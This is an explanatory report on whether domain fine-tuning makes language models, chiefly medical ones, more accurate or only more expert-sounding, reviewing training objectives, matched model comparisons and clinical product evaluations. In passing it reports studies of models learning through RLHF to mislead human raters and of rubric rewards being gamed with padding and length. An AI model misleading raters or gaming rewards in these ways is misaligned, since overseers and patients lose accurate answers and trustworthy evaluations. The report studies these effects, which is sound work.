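# Does domain fine-tuning make language models more accurate, or only make them sound expert?

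## What domain fine-tuning is and what it could change

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a general language model on material from one field, such as medical papers, court decisions or financial filings. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words the model produces. In this report, "base model" means the general model before this further training, even if it had already been trained to follow instructions. Companies and research groups have built specialised models for medicine, law and finance in this way, and they usually present them as more reliable in their field than the base model. The training could make the models more reliable, or it could make their answers sound more professional without correcting their mistakes.

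In an invented example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate. The base model says in everyday words to take one dose a week, never every day. The medically trained version answers: "Initiate methotrexate at 7.5 to 15 mg orally once daily, with folic acid supplementation and regular monitoring of blood counts and hepatic function." The second answer reads like a clinician's note, but it is dangerously wrong, because patients with this disease take the drug weekly and daily doses can kill. Changing "daily" to "weekly" would make it a good answer in the same style, so a reader who doesn't already know the dosing can't tell from the writing whether it is right.

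### What each stage of training rewards

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights over a huge body of text so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is an average over all N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

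Here $y_t$ is the actual token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence that is typical of the text scores as well as a true one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none, because it is trained to match the distribution of language. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match that distribution very poorly. Errors are hardest to avoid on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

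Continued pretraining applies the same next-token loss to raw text from one field. It is also commonly called domain-adaptive pretraining, as in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025). By the birthday argument, this could plausibly reduce errors, because a rare disease that appeared once in a general corpus may appear hundreds of times in a medical one. But the loss rewards predicting the phrasing of journal articles in the same way as it rewards predicting medical facts.

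Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but changes the text again, this time to example questions paired with answers for the model to imitate. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this step as next-token prediction on pairs of instructions and responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which training after pretraining changes the form of the answer, although the pretrained model already has the fact. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a raw pretrained Llama model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web text. Tülu 3, a model that has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

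Training a model to imitate expert answers rewards it for matching the expert's wording at every token, but only a few tokens determine whether a claim is true. Suppose the training answer on methotrexate correctly says "weekly", and count each of its 23 words as one token. A model that has learned the phrasing but not the dosing might give a probability of 0.9 to each of the other 22 words and 0.1 to "weekly", for an average loss of 0.20. A model that has learned the dosing but not the phrasing might give 0.9 to "weekly" and 0.5 to each of the other words, for an average loss of 0.67. The first model scores much better, even though its dosing answer is dangerous.

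Real training text can be just as lopsided. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) calculated how much weight each part of a set of questions and answers on housing law gets in the standard loss. Citation strings get 81%, the yes-or-no answers 5%, and stock prose the rest. In a set of American drug labels, the dose accounts for 14.9% of the training tokens. These are shares of the training text, so they do not show how often a trained model errs. The imbalance is also less serious than these shares suggest, because a citation is a claim that a lawyer can check. And once a model predicts the stock phrases almost perfectly, they add almost nothing to the loss, so less predictable tokens, including doses, drive the remaining training.

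Training on human preferences adds a comparison between better and worse answers, which SFT lacks because it shows the model only one good answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors write demonstrations for an SFT stage and then rank outputs from the model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the reward model to score the language model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this method fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Lambert describes the stage as largely a matter of style, with the signal attached to the whole response.

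So the signal rewards answers that raters approve of, and their approval is a guide to truth only as far as they can check the answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, reason that annotators look for shortcuts, since fluency is easier to judge than facts are to check, and that a confident statement is more easily taken as true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two versions of this among common errors in preference data, where longer answers look more helpful and raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, raise a worse possibility, that a model trained to maximize reward might get better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong. A rater without medical training could easily prefer the answer that wrongly gives a daily dose of methotrexate,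 though a rheumatologist would not. Some developers do train on experts' preferences, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), gives MedFound as an example.

RL can also score answers against a key. An exam question has one right option, so a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. This is the training signal closest to the truth, but it exists only where somebody has written a key. It also encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point and notes that penalising mistakes changes the incentive. If each wrong answer loses λ points, guessing beats abstaining on average only when p is above λ/(1+λ). For a three-point penalty, that threshold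 is 75%.

Most consultations have no answer key. Developers can use a rubric instead, a checklist written for each question, which another model applies to the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it does not. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for chest pain might have one essential item (call an ambulance), two important items and four optional ones, for a total weight of 3.6. A short answer that says to call an ambulance and meets one important item scores 1.7/3.6, or 0.47. A long answer that meets every item except the essential one scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72.

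*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the weakness of medical rubrics to this adding up of points, since a model can make up the points for a missed decision with unrequested advice. It includes one response in which the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Gunjal and colleagues also describe a variant without fixed weights, in which the judging model sees the rubric and gives the whole answer a single score. How much the crucial item counts relative to the padding then depends on the judging model.

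### Knowledge, willingness, confidence and register

These signals affect several properties of a model at once, and four are worth distinguishing. Knowledge is whether the model can produce the right fact. Willingness is whether it answers at all. Expressed confidence is how sure its wording sounds. Register is the manner of the writing, and expert register means the vocabulary, structure, length, precision and assurance typical of a professional. Confidence and register overlap, but either can occur without the other. For example, a specialist can use dense technical prose to say that the evidence is weak.

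Any of the four properties can change without the others. Kalai and colleagues describe two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure, while Model B always guesses and so scores higher on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Hosking and colleagues varied register and assertiveness using only a hidden instruction, such as to use long words and technical terms like an expert, which adds no medical knowledge. The properties can also be measured separately. Under the scoring scheme in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), raters mark each factual reply as correct, incorrect or abstained, and separately mark its wording as hedged, qualified or assertive.

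Abstention means declining to answer, or stating that the necessary information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, considers whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident enough to give it, and whether answering would conflict with human values. Only the first two concern factual reliability. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and error rate is the share it answers wrongly. These two shares and the share of abstentions add up to one, so a model that abstains less can raise both its accuracy and its error rate. A more accurate model does not necessarily abstain when it should, as *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports for general models.

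Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Other researchers count any claim that the source does not support, even if it is true. This report uses the word for both false claims and claims unsupported by the source. However, a hallucination rate means little unless we know which kind the study counted.

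Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it states with 90% confidence are true. A model that has little knowledge can still be well calibrated if it expresses low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Training that makes every answer sound confident without adding knowledge damages calibration, even if the number of errors stays the same.

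Domain fine-tuning could make a model more accurate, more expert-sounding, both, or neither. The worrying case is a model that only sounds more expert, because readers who take professional language as a sign of competence will trust it more, even though it makes just as many errors. A model that becomes more accurate without sounding more expert is a much smaller problem, though it may be harder to sell. If a model becomes both more accurate and more expert-sounding, some extra trust is justified, but readers can't tell how much from the prose.

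### Changed weights, retrieval and prompts

A company can also build a specialist without training anything. Retrieval searches for documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model, and prompting gives it instructions. Neither changes the weights. Ren and colleagues group medical systems by this distinction. The first group covers continued pretraining, SFT and RL, which usually adapt a model strongly to the field but need a lot of computing and data. The second covers prompting, retrieval, strategies that use more computation on each answer, and agents that work in several steps, which are cheaper and more flexible.

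A product with "medical" or "legal" in its name may therefore be a general model with a search index and a long hidden instruction. Its successes and failures are evidence about search and instructions, not about domain fine-tuning. The two approaches also fail differently. A model with a search tool can misreport a dosing page even when the tool finds the correct one, whereas a fine-tuned model working from memory has no page to consult. Many systems combine the approaches, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Ren and colleagues list Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, under supervised fine-tuning, prompting, extra computation and retrieval, but they list Medprompt only under methods that don't change the model's weights.

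### The case for specialisation

Proponents' first aim is to teach a model specialist knowledge. General training text contains little of the material specialists handle every day, and some of that material never reaches the public web. Ren and colleagues describe EHR-R1, a model trained on 3.5 million patient records. As Jeong and colleagues note, clinical notes differ from journal articles in form, jargon and even grammar, so a model trained on published text may misread them. Proponents also want to teach models the methods specialists use. DiagnoseGPT's training examples follow the stages of a diagnosis, from summarising symptoms to inferring a disease. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, also list trustworthiness, privacy, tool use and better-written answers as aims.

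Teaching a model a field's register is also a practical reason to fine-tune it. Heimann and Jacob point out that outside rules fix how professionals write certain facts, as with legal citations and drug labels. A lawyer cannot file a correct argument with citations in the wrong form, and "hepatic" is the right word in a clinical note.

Other arguments for domain fine-tuning concern privacy and cost. Jeong and colleagues explain that developers have adapted open models because the strongest commercial models are opaque and expensive to use and raise concerns about patient data. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, but it could also run the unadapted base model there with the same privacy. These arguments therefore support fine-tuning only if the extra training lets a small local model do work that would otherwise need a large remote one, which is again a question of accuracy.

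How much fine-tuning can improve accuracy depends partly on whether it teaches the model new facts or draws out facts it learned in pretraining. Lambert calls the second view the elicitation theory. He rejects it for the heavy training that leading general models now receive, but thinks it likely to hold for the lighter training useful for specialising a model. If he is right, light fine-tuning can still raise a model's score by making better use of what it learned in pretraining, but it adds little new knowledge.

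The most direct test compares a specialised model with its own base under the same conditions, as a matched pair. Jeong and colleagues use such pairs, for example BioMistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which share an architecture and a size and differ only in the medical training. The base needs to be chosen carefully, since a medical model may outperform a raw pretrained model simply because it was trained to answer questions. MediPhi started from a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 that already followed instructions, whereas Tanwar and colleagues trace the medical model Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha to the raw pretrained Llama 3. They also include Meta's own general instruction-tuned Llama 3, which helps separate the effect of medical training from that of ordinary training in how to respond.

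## Medical models tested against the models they were built from

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from. The group later extended the comparison to ten medical models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are built on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B. Meditron, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM were further trained mainly on papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research. The Med42 models were trained on medical exam questions, flashcards and instructions, and Clinical-Camel on a mix of chatbot conversations, papers and exam questions. The developers of OpenBioLLM did not disclose their data.

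Jeong and colleagues count 22 text datasets, although their list shows 21. Thirteen contain exam-style questions, including MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. The other eight use clinical notes, with questions such as whether the patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for. The researchers left out any model already trained on the exam being tested, so the exam results cover seven of the ten models.

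### A fair prompt and a test for chance

Each model answered zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and 3-shot, with three solved examples before it. Small changes in layout can change a model's score a lot, and the best layout may differ between models. So Jeong and colleagues generated ten random layouts, added one of their own, and combined these with ten random sets of examples to make 110 prompts. They tried every prompt on up to 500 validation questions and used the best one for each model on the real test. If a model's developer had published a layout for exam questions, as BioMistral's had, Jeong and colleagues kept that layout and varied only the examples.

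The best prompts for a medical model and its base model could differ in ways that look trivial. On one set of clinical knowledge questions, Clinical-Camel did best when "Question" was between asterisks and followed by an equals sign. Its base, Llama 2 70B, did best with the same instructions but with hash marks before "Question" and a colon after it.

They then used a paired bootstrap to check whether a difference in accuracy could be luck in the choice of test questions:

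1. Give both models the same n test questions. Score each question +1 if only the medical model got it right, −1 if only the base did, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong.
2. Draw n questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some questions will turn up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the questions drawn. This is the difference in accuracy on the resampled test.
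4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 differences, then cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.
5. Call the result a win for the medical model if the whole interval lies above zero, a loss if it lies below, and a tie if it includes zero.

In symbols, with $m_i$ and $b_i$ equal to 1 when the medical model and the base answer question i correctly, and 0 otherwise, the difference is

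$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - b_i)$$

Suppose that on a 100-question test, the medical model gets 12 questions right that the base model misses, and the base model gets 6 right that the medical model misses. The medical model leads by six points, but the interval runs from about −2 to +14, so this is a tie. With the same proportions on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the interval would run from about 3.7 to 8.3, a clear win. A tie therefore means that the test was too small to separate the models, not that they are equally good. Nine of the thirteen exam datasets have between 100 and 310 test questions, so some of the ties could easily be small gains that the tests couldn't detect. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the wins and losses are probably luck.

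### Exam questions and clinical notes

Each percentage below is a share of comparisons, where one comparison is one medical model against its base on one dataset.

| Questions and setting | Free output: win / tie / loss (%) | Answer letters only: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style, zero-shot | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Exam-style, 3-shot | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
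| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes, 3-shot | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

With free output, the medical models tied with their bases on about half of the exam comparisons and lost at least three times as often as they won. Their developers had presented them much more favorably. The ten models belong to seven families. For three families, the developers had not compared their model with its base, and no family's developers had run a significance test.

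Jeong and colleagues tested how much such shortcuts matter by rerunning their own analysis with them. They picked the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any higher score for the medical model as a win. The zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

Part of that jump is arithmetic, since without ties two equally good models would each win half the time. But making the base model use the medical model's prompt also raises the medical model's win rate. In the 3-shot exam test, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons with Llama 2 and lost 36.4%. When Llama 2 had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% and lost none, with the significance test still applied. A lead of a few points on one shared prompt is therefore weak evidence that the medical model is better,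 though this doesn't prove that any particular published gain is false.

### Why the medical models lost, and where they won

Many of the exam losses seem to have little to do with medicine. When models can write freely, the scoring program gives credit only if the text contains exactly one of the answer options, so a model that repeats the whole list or goes off topic gets none. In a second run, Jeong and colleagues allowed only the answer letters and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The 3-shot loss rate fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, but the win rate didn't rise, so the losses became ties.

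Almost all of this change comes from two small models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B. Calculated from the percentages, their losses make up 22 of the 34 with free output, but only 3 of the 13 with letters only. They could pick the right option about as well as their base models, but were much worse at writing it in the expected format. BioMedGPT-LM's developers had published little guidance on how to prompt it, so some of its failures may reflect poor prompts. Formatting failures inconvenience users, but they aren't false medical claims, so the 38.2% is not a measure of lost knowledge.

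On clinical notes, the zero-shot average combines two models that mostly improved with eight that lost more often than they won. Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel won 13 of their 16 comparisons and lost none, with gains of around 20 points or more on some datasets. The other eight models won 8 of 59 and lost 27. Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel were both built from the pretrained Llama 2 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and both had conversations in their training data. Meditron-70B started from the same base but was trained further only on guidelines and papers, and it won no comparisons and lost on six of the eight datasets. So a good part of the gain may come simply from learning to answer questions.

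Correct formatting can't be the whole explanation, though, because both models still won on seven of the eight datasets when the output could only be a letter. Results were mixed when the prompt included three solved examples, which show a raw model what to do. Clinical-Camel won on none of the three datasets tested this way and lost on two, while Med42-v1 still won on two. The other five datasets were excluded because their full-length notes left no room for examples. Comparing both models with Llama 2 70B after ordinary instruction training would settle the question most cleanly, but this study didn't include that comparison.

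The best sign that medical training added knowledge came after further fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the training questions of each dataset, using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices without changing the original weights. This taught both models the answer format, which removed most of the problem with stray output. On exam questions, the medical models won 53.8% of these comparisons and tied the rest. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. This round also left out the small exam sets, which made a gain of that size easier to detect.

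On clinical notes, the same procedure gave 90.7% ties. The medical training seems to have added a little exam knowledge and almost nothing that helped with real patient records. Jeong and colleagues point out that large public training collections often include PubMed, so the base models may have been trained on many of the same papers. Full fine-tuning, which they lacked the resources to run, might give a different result.

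### The evidence for real gains

BioMistral-7B is the clearest exception among the seven models in the exam test. It beat Mistral 7B on four of the 13 exam datasets zero-shot and on six 3-shot, and lost on none. Some of that advantage also came from answer format, because its 3-shot wins fell from six to one when the models could answer only with a letter. All four zero-shot wins remained, so some of the medical gain is probably real, although both models had low scores. The gain didn't carry over to clinical notes, where BioMistral lost on half of the datasets zero-shot.

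Tanwar and colleagues tested three model families on ten medical datasets and report that the medical model had the highest average accuracy in each family. Llama 3 8B averaged 69.45%, Meta's general instruction-tuned version 69.48%, and the medical version, Aloe, 72.44%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B averaged 75.24%, its general instruction-tuned version 78.33%, and its medical version 80.18%. The medical model MediPhi averaged 79.34%, compared with 78.85% for its base, Phi-3.5-Instruct.

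They ran no significance test, and some of the datasets look tiny. An anatomy score of 64.29% fits nine right answers out of 14, and a genetics score of 90.91% fits ten out of 11. If the genetics dataset has only 11 questions, one question moves the ten-dataset average by 0.9 points, more than MediPhi's entire gain.

Averaging only the four datasets that look larger gives a steadier comparison. Aloe then leads the general instruction-tuned model by 4.7 points in the Llama family and about 3 in the Qwen family, while MediPhi scores half a point below its base model. Almost all of the Llama lead comes from BioRED, a test of finding relations between genes, diseases and chemicals in paper abstracts. On MedQA, the medical Llama scores 60.6% and the general one 65.8%. The medical Qwen beats its general counterpart on all four datasets. This is decent evidence that medical fine-tuning can beat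 ordinary instruction training, but the benefit depends on the task.

The same authors also examined the weights, through what they call a tuning vector. This is just the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones:

$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Subtracting this vector from the medical Llama gives back the pretrained weights by definition, and the pretrained Llama had scored 69.45% on the same ten datasets. Yet when they subtracted it, average accuracy fell from 72.44% to 25.25%, which they present as a sign of how much the vector matters. The most likely explanation is the prompt. They prompted the resulting model the same way as the fine-tuned one, and it gave a valid answer format only 54.71% of the time, against 94.70% in the ordinary test of the pretrained Llama. The same weights apparently scored 69% or 25% depending on the prompt, which is the problem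 the separate prompt search was meant to fix.

The tuning vectors also give a rough idea of where the training acted. Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of each change lies along the main directions of the original weight matrix. For the medical Llama, the figure was between 0.75 and 0.97 in the attention layers, which move information between words. It was only 0.28 in two of the three matrices of the feed-forward layers, which other research links to stored facts. They conclude that fine-tuning writes new knowledge into the feed-forward layers. That may be right, but a new habit of phrasing would also need new directions, and this measure can't distinguish it from a new fact.

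Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) shows large gains on exam questions. It compares the 4- and 27-billion-parameter MedGemma models with general Gemma 3 models of the same sizes. On MedQA, the small MedGemma scored 64.4% against Gemma's 50.7%, and the large one scored 87.7% against 74.9%. Most other scores also rose, but the small model's score on college biology fell from 77.8% to 70.8%.

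The MedQA gains overstate what the training added. Google trained MedGemma on the training questions of the same exams, which teaches the style of the exam as well as the medicine. It also ran MedGemma at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, but ran the other models at their default settings. The evaluation of MedGemma's successor in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) has the same difference in settings. The larger MedGemma's MedQA score is labelled "with test-time scaling", meaning extra computation for each answer, and the Gemma 3 score isn't. Google ran each question only once and did no significance test.

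MedXpertQA, a harder exam that Google kept out of training, is a better guide. The small medical model scored 14.2% on it, against 11.6% for the model it was built from, and the large one scored 25.7% against 15.7%. The exam has 2,450 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain the large model's ten-point gap. Differences in settings might explain some of it, but probably not all, so this looks like a real improvement in accuracy.

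It also came from a different kind of training. The larger MedGemma had no continued pretraining on medical papers. Google trained it on a bigger model's responses to medical questions, including about 200,000 synthetic ones, and on the probabilities the bigger model gave to each token. For the smaller model, Google added medical images during pretraining but no further medical text, because it considered the original Gemma 3 mixture large and general enough. MedGemma's gains are therefore consistent with the weak results for models trained on PubMed. They suggest that training on questions answered by a stronger model improves exam accuracy more than continued pretraining on medical text.

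### Newer pairs

The ten models tested by Jeong and colleagues are now several generations old, and their base models had much less medical knowledge than current ones. The newest matched pair is in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, which compares a medical model with its base, Gemma 4 31B. Both were tested with and without "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In NAVER's tests, the untuned Gemma 4 scored 53.86% on MedXpertQA even without thinking, about twice MedGemma 27B's score. The sizes and test conditions differ a little, but the upgrade from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 seems to have added far more medical accuracy than Google's medical training did.

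| Test | Without thinking: base → KMed | With thinking: base → KMed |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 53.86 → 56.32 | 58.62 → 58.64 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 75.89 → 76.06 | 78.02 → 77.86 |
| NEJM AI exam questions | 75.54 → 78.03 | 79.49 → 79.75 |
| MedQA | 93.08 → 94.38 | 94.41 → 94.38 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 → 41.87 | 23.80 → 51.48 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 → 50.20 | 41.97 → 59.18 |

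The first four tests are multiple choice. In HealthBench, the tested model writes a free-text reply to a health conversation, and a judging model scores the reply with rubrics written by physicians. In thinking mode, the medical training did not change exam accuracy but more than doubled the score on HealthBench Hard. With thinking mode off, the exam scores rose by up to 2.49 points.

NAVER also applied the same recipe to another base model, Qwen3.8-27B. In thinking mode, all four exam scores rose by roughly 1 to 4 points. The largest gain on any exam was outside medicine, on the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 81.26% to 89.73%. Some of the medical gain may therefore come from getting better at hard exam questions in general.

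Training can make a model score much better on consultations while it gets worse at picking the right answer on an exam. In an intermediate step toward its final model, NAVER fine-tuned Gemma 4 on 50,000 simulated consultations with clinicians, plus some multiple-choice questions to protect its exam performance. Its HealthBench scores rose by almost 8 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.61 points on MedXpertQA and 3.16 on the JAMA cases. The final model avoided this loss because NAVER trained separate specialist models for exams and consultations and then combined them. *KMed-31B Technical Report* also cites a similar result from another project, ConRub-Med, in which reinforcement learning with rubrics raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its accuracy on MedXpertQA from 22.41% to 17.55%.

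The exam results in these studies don't measure tone. A multiple-choice test records only which option the model picked, so the mark is the same whether the model would have explained its choice in plain words or in confident clinical prose. The test also has no "I don't know" option. Exam accuracy can't show whether free-text answers contain fewer false statements.

HealthBench comes closer to real use, but its scores combine several qualities. KMed without thinking gained most on HealthBench Hard in awareness of context (8.95 to 36.22) and completeness (21.41 to 45.79). Its accuracy score rose less, from 34.90 to 43.98, and its communication quality score fell slightly. This pattern suggests that the model learned more than how to sound better. However, the scores aren't adjusted for length, and longer replies tend to meet more criteria.

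NAVER saw how large that effect can be when it compared two ways of computing the reward for its consultation specialist. The model trained with a reward that added up the individual criteria scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard, and the one trained with a single overall rating scored 50.50. After adjustment for length, the scores fell to 3.82 and 31.94, respectively. NAVER chose the overall rating.

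## Free-text medical answers and clinical AI products

Free-text answers have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice exams, so people have to judge them, and they take in style and content together. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a medically fine-tuned version of the general model PaLM 2, is the best-known early case. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to compare Med-PaLM 2's answers to consumer health questions with answers written by other physicians. The raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, reasoning and risk of harm, but not on inaccurate or irrelevant content. Lay raters, who judged only whether an answer addressed the question and how helpful it was, rated Med-PaLM 2 above its predecessor, Med-PaLM.

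Med-PaLM 2 also wrote longer answers than the physicians, and a longer answer can show more knowledge and reasoning. So the ratings are good evidence that people liked the answers, but much weaker evidence about errors. The model won on every axis except the one closest to an error rate, and even that axis counts padding along with false statements. The comparison also left out PaLM 2 itself, so it can't show what the medical training changed.

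Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA. Within months, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. Medprompt gives GPT-4 solved questions similar to the new one, along with reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote. It then runs the new question several times with the options in different orders and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning did nothing for PaLM 2. But it does show that a model could beat Med-PaLM 2's record score without medical fine-tuning.

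### Counting hallucinations

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure false content more directly in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They define a medical hallucination as any instance of misleading medical content, and they used a benchmark called Med-HALT. Some of its questions have no correct option, some are nonsense that the model should recognise, and some present a random answer as correct and ask the model to assess it. Other tasks test recall, such as giving a paper's title from its PubMed number. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25. As written, the formula has no separate mark for "I don't know", so abstaining is penalised as much as a false answer.

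The medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated around 60% of the time, far more than leading general models such as Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues infer that broad language understanding and reasoning arguably matter more for reliability than medical data.

That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it. All three medical models tested are fine-tuned versions of Llama, and two have only 13 billion parameters. The general models include OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, which are newer and use extra computation to reason before they answer. Nobody ran the untuned Llama models on the same questions, so PMC-LLaMA could have made far fewer errors than its base model and still finished near the bottom.

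Kim and colleagues also scored each answer by its similarity to the correct option and to the question, using a model that turns medical text into vectors. The medical models scored 0.1 to 0.4 and the best general models 0.7 to 0.9. This score is a poor measure of accuracy because a wrong answer can closely resemble the correct one, as "take methotrexate daily" resembles "take methotrexate weekly", and because half of the score rewards an answer just for resembling the question.

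The prompting results are more useful here because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced hallucinations fairly consistently across models. The phrase contains no medical facts, so some of the errors must have come from how a model used its knowledge, not from gaps in it. Internet search had less consistent effects. It helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking achieve the best result of all but helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less.

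### Two clinical products against three general models

Doctors mostly use medical AI as a finished product. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians, and UpToDate Expert AI is part of a long-established clinical reference service. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared both with general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a much revised version in June 2026.

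Neither product is known to use domain fine-tuning. The companies have not disclosed their base models or training, and Vishwanath and colleagues say both rely heavily on retrieval. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also describes OpenEvidence as retrieving from curated sources and citing them. The study tests finished products, so a poor result could come from the retrieval or from an underlying model weaker than GPT-5.2.

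The published study has three parts. The first two are 500 MedQA questions and 500 single-turn items from HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that NAVER used for KMed. HealthBench's rubrics cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following, so a reply can lose many points without containing a false statement.

The third part uses 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, typed into its internal, privacy-compliant version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and three physicians rated each answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4 each, and separately flagged harmful content and hallucinations. This part also included the AI summaries in Google Search. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose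 AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (of 100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
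| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude leads OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The products' exam answers also date from September to November 2025, but the researchers queried the general models in February 2026. For the real queries, they tested both products again in February, so that comparison is fairer.

On real queries, the general models scored well above the clinical products, which did about as well as Google's free search summary. All twelve physicians ranked the general models higher. But Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between systems in harmful content (P = 0.55) or hallucinations (P = 0.42). With only 100 queries and few answers flagged, they could easily have missed a real difference. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity (2.84), and the researchers suggest that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. UpToDate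 refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1 to 3% for the general models, and a refusal can lower a completeness rating without adding an error.

At a reviewer's request, Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers by type of failure. OpenEvidence had 4 notes about factual errors, against 3 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. It had 13 about disorganised answers, against 1 for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Claude, and 12 about omitted safety information, against 4 each. If the notes are representative, most of OpenEvidence's deficit came from omissions and poor organisation, though an omission can hurt a patient as badly as a false statement. The researchers devised the categories afterwards and kept them out of the main results, which seems right for 101 voluntary notes.

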